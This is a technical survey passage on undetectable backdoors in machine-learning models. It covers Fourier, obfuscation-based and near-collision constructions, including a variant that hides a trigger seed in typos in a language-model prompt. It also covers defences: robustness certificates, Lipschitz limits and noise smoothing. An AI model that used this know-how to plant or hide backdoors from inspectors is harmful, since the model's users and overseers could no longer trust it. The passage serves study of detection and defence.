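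Bogdanov and colleagues state this without proof, but the formula for the features makes it plausible. In an honest network, moving an input a distance r reduces the correlation between the old and new values of a feature to e^(−2π²r²). This is below 1% at r = ½, and the key's length is always at least 2. A shift as long as the key, in a direction chosen without looking at the weights, therefore leaves every feature almost uncorrelated with its old value, and the new answer is roughly a coin toss. An attacker who tries a few such shifts should soon find one that changes the answer. Changing a single coordinate by 1 works just as well, while the key in the example above changes 100 coordinates by about 2 each.

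This is a rough calculation, and a well-trained last layer could make the answers steadier on some data, especially when inputs have few coordinates. Changing the units of the inputs does not help the supplier much. If the bank scales its data down so that similar applications have similar features, the key keeps its length and so becomes larger relative to the data.

Undetectability implies that the attacker does equally well against the backdoored network. Anyone can run the attack and check whether it succeeded. If it succeeded noticeably less often on backdoored networks than on honest ones, its success rate would give an efficient way to detect backdoors, which the theorem rules out.

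"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022) did not claim that these networks were free of natural adversarial examples. It says that learning over random features is "not impervious" to them, but cites theoretical and experimental evidence that networks with random hidden layers resist attack better than most. It also notes that the last layer could come from a procedure that certifies linear models as robust. Such a certificate limits how much the answer changes when the features change, but not how much the features change when the input does, and in this network a small change to the input changes the features completely.

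Other theoretical work on random features is also discouraging. A model needs more than about dN parameters to fit N training examples both exactly and smoothly, but extra width doesn't always make a model robust. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (2023) proves that random features with ordinary training give a non-robust model at any width. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) studies random-feature regression in which training prepares the model for altered inputs. It derives an exact formula for the error on such inputs when the number of examples, the number of coordinates and the width all grow in proportion, and shows that making the network much wider can increase this error. Both results concern the type of network that the 2022 backdoor construction imitates, not the construction itself.

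A backdoored classifier can pass for a robust one only if honest training produces a robust classifier. In the Fourier construction, an honestly trained network is not robust to changes as large as the key. The weights do not reveal the backdoor, but the buyer would have received a model vulnerable to such changes from an honest supplier too.

The theorem still shows that a network's weights can contain a secret that no efficient algorithm can find by examining them. The secret also has some practical value to its owner. In Bogdanov and colleagues' comparison, the attacker without a key has full access to the model. A loan applicant usually has no access and only one chance to apply, so a fixed change that is sure to reverse the answer is more useful to them than one that works half the time.

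### Hiding the check by obfuscation

A supplier who wants both a robust starting model and unreadable weights could keep the signature check and scramble the program around it using a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. The technique rewrites a circuit (a program built from logic gates) without changing what it computes. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a rewritten circuit came from.

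Goldwasser and colleagues considered obfuscation in 2022 and judged its guarantee too weak for white-box undetectability. The guarantee covers only circuits that behave identically, but a backdoored model behaves differently from the original on triggered inputs. An obfuscated network would also stand out among ordinary ones. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) found a way to avoid both problems in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*.

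They dealt with the second by changing what counts as honest training. In their "honest obfuscated pipeline", the firm trains a network by any method, converts it into a circuit, obfuscates the circuit, and converts it back into a network before release. Firms have an innocent reason to do this, since weights can reveal a firm's methods and parts of its training data. A dishonest firm follows the same steps but adds a backdoor to the circuit just before obfuscating it.

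The difference in behaviour comes from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a random seed of λ bits into a string of 2λ bits that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. The backdoored circuit contains one of these 2λ-bit strings. The backdoor activates only if the low-order digits of the input contain a seed that generates the string and a valid signature on the rest of the input.

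If the firm had put a truly random string in the circuit instead, no efficient inspector would notice the replacement. There are 2^(2λ) strings of that length and only 2^λ seeds, so a random string almost certainly has no seed. In that case the backdoor can never activate, and the circuit gives the same output as the honest one on every input. Obfuscation makes these two circuits indistinguishable. Since no efficient inspector can detect either difference, none can tell the real backdoored model from the honest one.

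Kalavasis and colleagues explain why the generator can't be replaced with a hard logic puzzle, so that the backdoor exists only if the puzzle has a solution. Undetectability has to hold against every efficient inspector, and for any particular puzzle, some inspector might have the solution built in. The supplier therefore needs a way to generate random puzzles that are hard on average.

Theorem 4.2 of the later paper gives a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, which the 2022 paper had left open for natural training procedures. For any ε > 0, the key-holder can bring the network's output to within ε of a chosen value by changing each input coordinate by at most ε. The later paper extends the method to language models by hiding the seed in the wording of a prompt, for instance in a pattern of deliberate typos. That version is replicable, and it assumes that a suitable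 way of hiding messages in text exists.

Bogdanov and colleagues object that the honest models in this theorem are contrived, since even they must contain obfuscated circuits written as neural networks. They add that known obfuscation methods are far too inefficient to use, and Kalavasis and colleagues themselves describe their constructions as purely theoretical. The theorem still holds, but it does not show that backdoors in ordinary networks are undetectable. A bank can refuse obfuscated networks. If it accepts one, it cannot interpret the weights and is in much the same position as a bank that can only send queries.

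Within its limits, this construction supports the claim about robustness that the Fourier construction does not. A robust network stays robust after honest obfuscation, up to a small approximation error. The backdoored version has an adversarial example near every input, but an inspector with all the weights cannot efficiently distinguish it from the honestly obfuscated network.

### How the hardness assumptions stand in December 2026

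The evidence for the lattice assumption has grown since 2020. The original reduction for CLWE relied on lattice problems being hard for quantum computers, so it left open the possibility that they are hard only for classical computers and CLWE is easy. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) closed this gap with a direct reduction from LWE. An efficient algorithm for CLWE would therefore also solve LWE, which cryptographers have attacked for two decades. Through LWE, it would solve worst-case lattice problems, by a classical route as well as a quantum one.

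Known algorithms for CLWE come close to the limit that this reduction implies. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), fitting polynomials of degree about γ² solves ℓ-dimensional CLWE in time ℓ^(O(γ²)) when the noise is small and fixed. If LWE is as hard as researchers believe, no algorithm can solve CLWE in less than about ℓ^(γ^(2−4δ)) time for suitably related γ and ℓ and any small constant δ > 0. A much faster algorithm for CLWE would therefore be a breakthrough on LWE too.

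In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues noted that lattice assumptions had received extensive scrutiny when the United States chose its post-quantum standards. They added that neural networks had not compromised any standard cryptographic method and that nobody expected them to. That expectation now looks doubtful, because Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses described in their joint statement of 5 December 2026 while testing unreleased AI models.

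The two companies say the post-quantum standards are unaffected, and several of those standards depend on lattice problems. A fast general algorithm for such problems would threaten them, so the findings presumably do not include one. That is mildly reassuring for the Fourier theorem, but it is not evidence that no such algorithm exists. The standards also use lattices with extra structure and fixed sizes, while the theorem relies on general lattices as their dimension grows, so a result about one does not necessarily hold for the other.

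The ReLU version depends on weaker foundations. The hardness of sparse PCA comes from the planted clique problem, which starts with a network of n people in which any two are friends with probability ½. The task is to tell whether somebody has secretly picked k people and made them all friends with one another. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem as widely believed to be intractable when k is below √n, and bases a new backdoor on it. But planted clique has no worst-case guarantee like that of lattice problems. An inspector can also solve it in about n^(log n) steps, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential, by checking every group of slightly more than 2·log₂n people.

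Choudhary and colleagues assume that sparse PCA is hard only when the extra variance θ is much smaller than k√(log d/t), where k is now the number of coordinates in the secret direction and t is the number of sample vectors. The 2022 appendix allows θ to be a constant, with about as many vectors as coordinates and k smaller than √d. In that range, an inspector could read off the key by measuring the variance of one coordinate at a time. For example, with a million coordinates, a million vectors, k = 32 and θ = 1, each coordinate in the key has about 3% extra variance, while the sampling error is about 0.14%.

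To escape the variance test, the supplier would have to reduce θ, in this example to well below 0.12. For inputs of length 1, the appendix also requires the shift along the secret direction to be longer than 1/θ, so the key would move an input by more than eight times the input's length.

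## Whether robustness certificates or smoothness requirements rule such backdoors out

A bank that cannot find a backdoor might try to prove that there is none. It would have to show only that no small change to a loan application alters the model's answer, and could do so without knowing how a supplier might have cheated. A robustness certificate is a checkable proof of this for changes up to a stated size, and a certifier is a program that looks for such proofs. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues described undetectable backdoors as a roadblock to certifying robustness. Their argument holds for every certifier that can only query the model, but for certifiers that read the weights it holds only for some training procedures.

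### The roadblock argument

A certifier can accept a bad model or reject a good one. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls a verifier sound if it never misses a violation, though it may raise false alarms, and complete if it never raises a false alarm. The bank needs soundness most, because a false alarm makes it lose a good model, but a missed violation defeats the purpose of checking.

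Let C be a sound certifier that runs in polynomial time and accepts a model only if, on most inputs, no change up to size r alters the answer. Suppose the supplier has a backdoor that never needs a change larger than r. The argument then takes three steps:

1. Every backdoored model h̃ has an input with a different answer within distance r of almost every input. C is sound, so it never accepts h̃.
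2. C is itself an efficient test. If the backdoor is undetectable to it, then | Pr[C accepts h] − Pr[C accepts h̃] | ≤ negl(n), where h is an honest model.
3. The second probability is zero, so C accepts honest models with only negligible probability.

C therefore rejects nearly every honest model, including the robust ones. It is sound, but hardly more useful than a program that rejects every model. Even if C is allowed to wrongly accept backdoored models 1% of the time, it accepts honest ones at most about 1% of the time. Certifying one input at a time doesn't help either, because the bank could run C on a randomly drawn application. That procedure would also be an efficient test, so the same limit applies.

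The argument assumes that the certifier is sound in practice as well as in theory. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) found bugs in leading verifiers by testing them on networks with known counterexamples.

### When a certificate exposes the backdoor

The inequality in step 2 also limits which backdoors the supplier can hide. If C accepts 90% of honest models and no backdoored ones, it has an advantage of 0.9 as a detector, so the backdoor is detectable. More generally, suppose honest models have an efficiently checkable certificate with more than negligible probability, and the certificate covers changes as large as the backdoor's. Then no white-box undetectable backdoor of that size exists for that training procedure. This follows from the definitions alone, so it holds under any cryptographic assumption.

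Linear classifiers are a simple example. If the classifier outputs the sign of ⟨w, x⟩ + b, the smallest change to x that reverses the output has Euclidean length |⟨w, x⟩ + b| / ‖w‖, which anybody with the weights can compute. If honest training reliably keeps this distance above 0.5 on ordinary applications, no supplier can hide a key that changes an application by less than 0.5. The bank would see on opening the file if the supplier had delivered something other than a linear classifier.

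A certificate must measure changes to the input in a way that covers those the key-holder makes. A proof covering Euclidean changes of up to 0.5 does not protect against a key-holder who completely rewrites a single field, if doing so moves the input by 3.

The bank must also be able to obtain the certificate. Even if an honest model is robust and a short proof of its robustness exists, the bank may have no efficient way to find that proof. The bank can then ask the supplier to deliver a proof with the model. An honest supplier may be able to do this, for instance by training the model in a way that also produces the proof, but a dishonest one cannot, because the claim to be proved is false. If honest suppliers cannot find proofs either, asking for one does not help the bank, and the backdoor may stay undetectable.

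### "Any conceivable robust learning algorithm"

The 2022 paper extends its warning to "any conceivable robust learning algorithm". This is accurate for the signature construction, which works with every training procedure but is only black-box undetectable, although it seems to contradict the linear example. A bank that rents the model over the internet cannot tell a certifiably robust h from the altered h̃, but if it has the weights it can run the certifier, which accepts h and, because it is sound, rejects h̃.

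Certifying robustness from queries alone is impossible even without cryptography. After any feasible number of queries, some function matches all the answers but gives a different answer at an untested point next to x, so a sound certifier with no other information about the model can never certify it as robust at x. Assuming that the model is a small, fast program rather than an arbitrary function does not help, because the backdoored model h̃ from the signature construction is such a program.

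If the bank knows how fast the model's output can change as the input changes, a single query at x gives a minimum distance to any input with a different answer. The bank should not rely on the supplier's claim that the model is smooth, but it can check the weights or impose smoothness by averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of the input.

The obstacle to certifiers that read the weights is established only where someone has proved that a white-box undetectable backdoor exists. The Fourier construction is weak evidence for this obstacle, because honest Fourier networks are not robust to changes as large as the key, and a certifier is right to reject them all at that size. The obfuscated networks of Kalavasis and colleagues are stronger evidence. An honest network of this kind can be robust, but no efficient and sound certifier can recognise this from the weights, because it would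 then distinguish the honest network from the backdoored one. Even this difficulty would disappear if the supplier could attach a checkable proof of robustness.

The 2022 argument shows that the bank cannot expect to certify every model a supplier might send. It can still announce in advance that it will accept only models of a kind it knows how to certify, even if they are less accurate.

### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

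One such kind of model has a built-in limit on how fast its output can change. The Lipschitz constant of a function f, as Scaman and Virmaux (2018) define it in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖₂ ≤ L·‖x − y‖₂ for all x and y.

Suppose a classifier scores each category and chooses the one with the highest score, and the top score on x leads the next by g. If the vector of scores has Lipschitz constant L, a change of length r to x can shift the difference between two scores by at most √2·L·r, so no change shorter than g/(√2·L) alters the answer. With L = 1 and a lead of 0.7, that length is about 0.5.

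A backdoor that reverses answers with tiny changes cannot meet a limit like this. If writing a signature into the last digits of an application moves it by 0.01 and wipes out a lead of 0.7, L must be at least about 50. The bank has to check the leads as well as L, because a supplier can divide every score by 100, which divides both L and the leads by 100 without changing any answers.

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing L exactly is NP-hard even for networks with two layers. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved the same for other measures of distance, and showed that even approximating L within a constant factor is NP-hard for networks with three or more layers. Finding the lowest output of a convex network is easy, but Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) proved in *Convex Networks Remain Hard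 to Certify* that deciding whether L reaches a given threshold is NP-complete even for convex networks with one hidden layer and all output weights equal to 1.

The difficulty grows with the number of inputs. A ReLU network is made of flat pieces, and a network with d inputs and a single hidden layer of n units has on the order of nᵈ pieces. For a loan form with five numerical fields and 100 units, that is around 10¹⁰ pieces, which a computer can go through one by one. A photograph has far too many inputs for this to be feasible.

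None of this gives a dishonest supplier much cover. NP-hardness means that no efficient method works on every network, unless P = NP, whereas the bank needs a method only for networks from the training procedure it has chosen. It can also make do with an upper bound on L. For a network with weight matrices M₁, …, M_K and activation functions that never stretch distances, such as ReLU,

L ≤ ‖M₁‖·‖M₂‖·…·‖M_K‖,

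where ‖M‖ is the most that the matrix M can lengthen a vector of length 1. The product is quick to compute and never too low, so a certifier that uses it is sound.

The product bound can be far too high, though. It is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most, and the activations between layers tend to prevent this. In an idealised calculation with random directions, Scaman and Virmaux found that the bound is too high by a factor of about π per activation layer, or about 100 for a network with five weight matrices. A certifier that overestimates L a hundredfold certifies changes only a hundredth as large as it should, so a bank could reject good models.

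Designers avoid this by building the limit into the network before training, so that training has to find accurate weights within it. How they do this affects what the network can learn. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, trained networks to fit the line y = 50x under various limits on L. A method that limits each layer separately could fit the line only once the overall limit reached about 100. Their own design, which controls L for the whole network directly, could fit it at 50, the lowest limit at which any network could.

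If honest training under such a limit gives reasonably large leads, the model comes with a robustness certificate, and no undetectable backdoor can reverse its answers with input changes smaller than the certified size.

### What an upper limit allows

A model that ignores its input has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so it is perfectly robust but useless. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) report a milder form of this fault in real networks. They could change the content that determines the class of almost any image without changing the network's internal activations. An invariance-based adversarial example is an input altered so that the correct answer changes but the model's answer stays the same.

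Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that training for robustness can make a model more vulnerable to such examples. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) give a geometric explanation in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Suppose the closest image to x with a different correct label lies at distance s. A model that is robust at x beyond s gives both images the same answer, so it must be wrong about one of them. In their example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. A smaller radius avoids this error, but the model may still react to larger changes that mean nothing to people. An ideal measure of distance would always put images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing one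 is as hard as the classification task.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a model with a robustness certificate. For 87% of the test digits, the certificate guaranteed the correct answer under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers altered digits within that limit and asked people to label the results. The model's labels matched people's on only about 60% of the automatically altered digits, and on 12% of those that one of the researchers had altered by hand. The certificate was correct, but a change of 0.4 per pixel is enough to change which digit people see.

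Robust classifiers for photographs tolerate much smaller changes, so the digit result does not carry over directly. Their robustness to small changes still leaves considerable room for them to group images differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Seventeen other robust classifiers, not used to make the images, agreed with a given person 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. Because the images were designed to produce disagreement and were not small alterations of ordinary photographs, the study does not measure how common invariance-based examples are.

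The natural remedy is to add a lower limit. A function is bi-Lipschitz if, for some positive L₁ and L₂,

L₁·‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L₂·‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

The upper limit guards against oversensitivity, and the lower limit keeps the network from ignoring meaningful differences, as *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) explains. But the bank can't impose a lower limit on a whole classifier, because a continuous function from many real coordinates to a few must send some different inputs to the same output. A loan classifier is also supposed to give many different people the same answer. A designer can impose a lower limit on some layers, and Bogdanov and colleagues assume this in their July 2026 paper, where the backdoor is in the layer without one.

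### A backdoor that makes distant inputs nearly collide

In the backdoors described so far, the key-holder makes a small change that alters the answer. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa's key-holder makes a large change that leaves the output almost exactly as it was. An upper limit on the Lipschitz constant does not forbid this, however strict the limit. Their theorem covers deep networks that meet three constraints:

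- The first layer multiplies the n input coordinates by a matrix A of random Gaussian numbers and returns m numbers, far fewer than n. Training leaves this layer frozen.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances much.
- The inputs are whole numbers.

The key amounts to a vector z of whole numbers that A maps almost to zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, adding z to any input barely changes the first layer's output. The upper limit on the later layers keeps the difference small through to the final output. Their lower limit protects the supplier's monopoly because it prevents these layers from bringing well-separated points together. Anyone who finds two distant inputs with nearly equal final outputs must therefore have found a near-collision in the first layer, and with it a vector like z.

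If inputs could be fractions, anyone could find a key, because A has more columns than rows and basic algebra therefore gives nonzero solutions of Az = 0. Rounding such a solution to whole numbers can change each coordinate by up to ½, and these errors add up, so the rounded vector no longer works. Finding a short whole-number vector z with Az very close to zero is a lattice problem, believed to be hard for the same reasons as the problems behind the Fourier construction.

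Digital images and most forms already consist of whole numbers, so the last constraint is easy to meet. The first constraint is more restrictive, since image classifiers normally train their first layer and do not reduce the whole picture to a few random sums.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the honest and backdoored models are within a total variation distance of about √(m/n). The total variation distance between two sources of models is

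max over all events S of | Pr[h in S] − Pr[h̃ in S] |,

so it is also the largest advantage that any test can have, even with unlimited computing time. The earlier white-box backdoors hide only from efficient inspectors.

But √(m/n) is not negligible. If the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold, the bound is about 0.1, which allows a detector to do noticeably better than chance. A bound of 0.01 requires ten-thousandfold compression. If a firm sells t such models, each with its own key, the bound for an inspector who examines all of them can grow by a factor of up to t, so a bound that starts at 0.1 soon becomes useless. The theorem therefore does not exclude an efficient detector, though this does not show that one exists.

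A supplier can hide a secret even from someone with unlimited computation because honest networks also contain near-collisions, which are pairs of very different inputs that the first layer maps to almost the same numbers. Suppose each input has n = 1,000 yes-or-no entries and the first layer outputs m = 10 numbers. One can choose more than 2⁵⁰⁰ inputs that all differ from one another in at least 100 places. The first layer turns each into just ten numbers of moderate size, so at least two of the inputs must agree to more than ten decimal places in all ten numbers. The supplier's advantage is that it knows such a pair.

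The total variation bound leads to the same conclusion for the exact near-collisions that the supplier uses. Every backdoored model on which the key works has a near-collision at least this close, so an honest model must also have one with probability at least about 1 − √(m/n). The bank therefore cannot expect a certificate that an honest network of this kind has no such near-collisions, because most of these networks do have them. In the roadblock argument, by contrast, honest models are robust but the certifier cannot tell that they are. Here, honest and backdoored networks share the same flaw, and only the supplier knows how to exploit it in the network it delivers.

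### What the key is worth

Bogdanov and colleagues measure this exclusive knowledge by the backdoor's strength. For a pair of inputs x and x′, consider how far apart the outputs are relative to the inputs:

ρ(x, x′) = ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖.

For near-collisions, lower is better from the attacker's point of view, and

strength = (lowest ρ that an efficient attacker without the key can reach) / (ρ that the key-holder reaches).

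A strength of 1 means that the key gives the attacker no advantage. For backdoors that exploit sensitivity, the comparison is reversed because the attacker wants ρ to be high. By this reversed comparison, the Fourier key did worse than no key.

In small tests, Bogdanov and colleagues measured a strength of roughly 10⁹, meaning that the key-holder's outputs were about a billion times closer together, relative to the distance between the inputs, than those an attacker could reach without the key. This figure depends on which attacks have been tried, and a better lattice algorithm would lower it. The theorem covers all efficient attackers, but only for large enough networks and only if the lattice assumption holds.

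They also trained a network of the required form on Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of small grey pictures of clothing in ten categories, and it labelled about 89% of them correctly. That is respectable for a simple network, so the constraints do not prevent useful learning on an easy task. However, the pictures have only 784 pixels each, which is too few for the undetectability theorem to give a strong guarantee. Leaving constants aside, √(m/n) is about 0.04 even if the first layer outputs a single number, and it rises with each additional output. The experiment therefore provides evidence only about accuracy. It is an open question whether larger networks with a frozen, compressing first layer could compete on harder tasks.

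A strength of 10⁹ is also less alarming for a classifier than it sounds, because the bank acts on the category, and two applications get the same category whether their scores agree to nine decimal places or only roughly. Anyone can find distant inputs with the same answer by picking two very different approved applications. To do harm, the key-holder needs a pair whose correct answers differ, and the key does not guarantee one. On a photograph with 256 shades of grey, adding a vector of small whole numbers may look like faint noise, in which case the answer should stay the same. On a form where 0 and 1 stand for "no" and "yes", the same vector could turn an honest application into a very different one, provided the result is still a valid form.

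Attackers without a key can also do well by this more practical standard. Tramèr and colleagues' automated method altered digits by borrowing strokes from other images, without access to any model. The key matters most where a system relies on outputs being almost identical, such as one that recognises a face or a duplicate file by comparing a short list of numbers computed by a network. Such a system would treat two very different inputs as the same if their numbers matched.

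### Proof of who trained a model

Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a harmless use for the same secret. Only the trainer can efficiently produce two distant inputs with almost equal outputs, so producing such a pair could prove who trained the model, for instance if someone copies it and sells it as their own.

Existing methods of proving ownership of a model are vulnerable to false claims. Many use fingerprinting, which compares how two models respond to a chosen set of test inputs. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, showed that a dishonest developer can choose inputs so easy that independently trained models all respond alike, and then accuse their owners of copying. With one fingerprinting method and a set of dog photographs, this manipulation reduced the average distance between independent models and the accuser's model from 0.131 to 0.093. The distance for actual copies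 was 0.108, so the independent models now appeared closer to the accuser's model than the copies did. Shao and colleagues propose requiring the responses to match a signature fixed in advance, which stopped all the false claims in their tests.

To make a false claim against an independent model with a near-collision, someone would have to solve the lattice problem for that model's first layer. But as with the Fourier key, anyone who sees the two inputs can subtract one from the other to recover the secret, then make the same claim. The trainer would need to register the pair with a trusted party beforehand, with a date, as Shao and colleagues' procedure requires for fingerprints, or use a cryptographic proof of knowledge that does not reveal the pair.

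A thief could also tamper with the evidence by making small random changes to the first layer's weights, which would spoil an agreement to nine decimal places. Retraining only the later layers leaves the near-collision in place as long as they still don't stretch distances much. The proof shows only who drew the first layer. If a second firm uses that layer and trains the later ones on its own data, the first firm can still produce the pair.

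## A proof that added noise removes small-change backdoors, and where it stops

A bank that cannot tell whether a supplier's model is smooth can smooth the model's answers itself. For each loan application, the bank makes many copies, adds random noise to the numbers in each one, runs the model on all of them, and uses the average of the answers. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues called this "evaluation-time immunization", because it happens each time the bank evaluates an application and does not change the model. The bank needs to run the model but does not need to inspect it. Theorem 7.1 of their paper limits how far a small change to an application can move the averaged answer. The limit holds for every model, including one with an undetectable backdoor.

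### The two halves of Theorem 7.1

Let h be the model the supplier delivers, and suppose it outputs a number between −1 and 1, such as a score for how likely the applicant is to repay. The smoothed model is

h_σ(x) = E[h(x + z)],

where z is a list of d independent normal draws with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise scale, and E is the average over all possible draws.

The first half of the theorem is about robustness. For any two inputs x and y,

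|h_σ(x) − h_σ(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ)·‖x − y‖,

where e is about 2.718, so e√2 is about 3.84. The smoothed model therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 3.84/σ, whoever trained h and whatever they hid in it. The bound needs no cryptographic assumption, and unlimited computing time does not help an attacker get around it.

The second half is about accuracy. Let the ground truth f* be the function that gives each application its correct score, and let a model's error be the average distance between its scores and the correct ones. If f* has Lipschitz constant L, and inputs are uniform on a set of positive volume, then

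error of h_σ ≤ error of h + 2Lσ√d.

The bank needs h_σ to be accurate on most applications and its scores to barely move under small changes. If both hold, most applications keep roughly the right score after a small change, even one computed with the backdoor key.

### Why a malicious model cannot react to a small change

The model receives only noisy copies. When x and y are close together, a noisy copy of x looks much like a noisy copy of y, so even a maliciously built model has little to tell them apart by. To put a number on this, let p_x be the bell-shaped density of the noisy copies of x. The smoothed score at x is the integral of h(t)·p_x(t) over all points t, so

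|h_σ(x) − h_σ(y)| = |∫ h(t)·(p_x(t) − p_y(t)) dt| ≤ ∫ |p_x(t) − p_y(t)| dt,

because h(t) always lies between −1 and 1. The last integral is twice the share of each bell that lies outside the other.

The two bells have the same shape and differ only in their position along the line from x to y. All other directions drop out of the calculation, which leaves two ordinary bell curves whose centres are r = ‖x − y‖ apart. The share outside the overlap equals the probability that a standard normal number falls between −r/(2σ) and r/(2σ). That interval has length r/σ, and the standard normal density never exceeds 1/√(2π), so the probability is at most r/(σ√(2π)). Doubling it gives

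|h_σ(x) − h_σ(y)| ≤ √(2/π)·‖x − y‖/σ.

The constant √(2/π) is about 0.80, nearly five times smaller than the theorem's. If two inputs are 0.1σ apart, the noise distributions around them overlap by 96%, and their smoothed scores differ by at most 0.08. No smaller constant works for every model. If a model outputs 1 on x's side of the plane halfway between x and y, and −1 on y's side, the difference in smoothed scores divided by the distance in units of σ approaches √(2/π) as x and y move together.

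Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, reached the same constant by bounding the slope of the smoothed function. They state it for σ = 1 and outputs between 0 and 1, but their proof requires only that outputs have an absolute value of at most 1, so it also covers scores from −1 to 1. *GREAT Score* (2023) gives the version for any noise scale. If outputs do lie between 0 and 1, the constant can be halved, because subtracting ½ from every output reduces the maximum absolute value to ½ without changing the differences between outputs.

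The 2022 paper's proof of this half omits a cross term, the 2ab in (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b². The paper's bound still holds, because the overlap argument proves a stronger bound.

The argument relies on bounded outputs. If a model could output a billion on a few rare inputs, a few noisy copies could change the average a lot. The bank can enforce the bound itself by clipping scores to the allowed range before averaging them. The argument also treats h as a fixed function, so it does not cover a rented model whose owner can change the answers from one query to the next.

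### Why the average stays accurate

The error of the smoothed model at an input x has two sources:

h_σ(x) − f*(x) = E[h(x + z) − f*(x + z)] + (E[f*(x + z)] − f*(x)).

The second source of error is the effect of averaging on the ground truth. A noisy copy lies at distance ‖z‖ from x, so its correct score differs from that of x by at most L‖z‖. The average length of z is at most σ√d, which limits this part of the error to Lσ√d. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (2018) proves the same bound for convex functions. The bound in Theorem 7.1 is twice as large.

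This part of the error is often smaller than Lσ√d. If the correct score rises along a straight line, the noisy copies that score too high cancel those that score too low, and averaging changes nothing. The error approaches Lσ√d only if the correct score has a sharp peak or dip at x and changes equally fast in every direction. If the correct score depends on only k of the d coordinates, noise in the others has no effect on it, and the bound becomes Lσ√k. For k = 25 and d = 10,000, that bound is 20 times smaller.

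The first source is the model's own error on noisy copies. The bank knows how well the model does on ordinary applications, so it needs the noisy copies, taken together, to resemble ordinary applications. The theorem assumes uniform inputs for this reason, since moving evenly spread points by random amounts leaves them evenly spread, except that some near the edge of the set fall outside it.

When a set has many dimensions, nearly all of its points lie near its edge. Suppose an input has 10,000 coordinates, each ranging over an interval of length w, and let σ = 1. About half of the noisy copies stay in range in every coordinate if w is about 11,500. If the set is much smaller, nearly all noisy copies fall outside it, where the bank has no evidence about the model's answers. The accuracy bound is therefore best read as applying to sets that are very large compared with the noise. The robustness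 bound does not have this limitation, because it holds for every pair of points and requires no assumption about the data.

### A worked example

This example applies the theorem to assumed values, not measurements. Suppose inputs have d = 10,000 coordinates, the delivered model has an error of 0.1, the ground truth has L = 0.001, and the bank uses σ = 1. The noise adds at most 2 × 0.001 × 1 × 100 = 0.2 to the error, so the smoothed model's error is at most 0.3. On a scale from −1 to 1, an average error of 0.3 allows up to 30% of applications to be off by 1.

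The theorem excludes a change in score of more than ¼ only if the input moves by less than 0.25/3.84, or about 0.065. With the smaller constant, the limit is 0.31. If the coordinates are bits, flipping one moves the input by 1, so the guarantee doesn't cover even a single flipped bit with either constant. A backdoor that writes a signature into the input would usually have to flip many bits.

To cover one flipped bit, the bank would need a noise scale of about 3.2 with the smaller constant, which raises the bound on the added error to 0.64. With the theorem's own constant, the noise scale would be about 15 and the bound about 3.1, which is useless because scores between −1 and 1 can never be wrong by more than 2. In general, guaranteeing that no input change of length up to r moves the score by more than τ requires a noise scale of σ = c·r/τ, where c is either constant. The bound on the added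 error is then 2cLr√d/τ.

Even L = 0.001 is a strong assumption here. Two strings of 10,000 bits are never more than 100 apart, so the correct scores of any two applications differ by at most 0.1. A bank that gave everyone the same score, halfway between the highest and lowest correct ones, would have an error of at most 0.05. The accuracy bound can beat this constant score only if some inputs are more than 4σ√d apart, which is 400 in this example. Strings of bits also have no volume, so strictly speaking the accuracy half does not apply to them. A noise scale of 1 also hides much of the information in them. Someone guessing a bit from its noisy value would be right about 69% of the time.

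The noise in this example moves each copy by about 100 and protects against changes of less than 1. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (Saremi and Srivastava, 2020) describes this mismatch as a fundamental difficulty for smoothing in high dimensions. Noise with scale σ has a total length of about σ√d because it spreads over all d directions. An attacker moves the input in one direction, where the noise is typically only about σ, and the overlap of the two bells depends only on that direction. As inputs gain coordinates, the noise damages more of the input without providing more protection.

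### The cost of averaging

The bank cannot compute the exact average over all possible noise, so it draws some noisy copies and averages their scores. By Lemma 7.4 of the 2022 paper, an estimate within 0.01 of the true average, with 95% confidence, takes about 74,000 evaluations of the model. An estimate within 0.1 takes about 740. The formula behind these figures is

number of evaluations = 2·ln(2/δ)/ε²,

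where ε is the precision and δ the chance of missing it. The number of coordinates does not appear in it, and neither does the size of the model, though a larger model takes longer to run each time.

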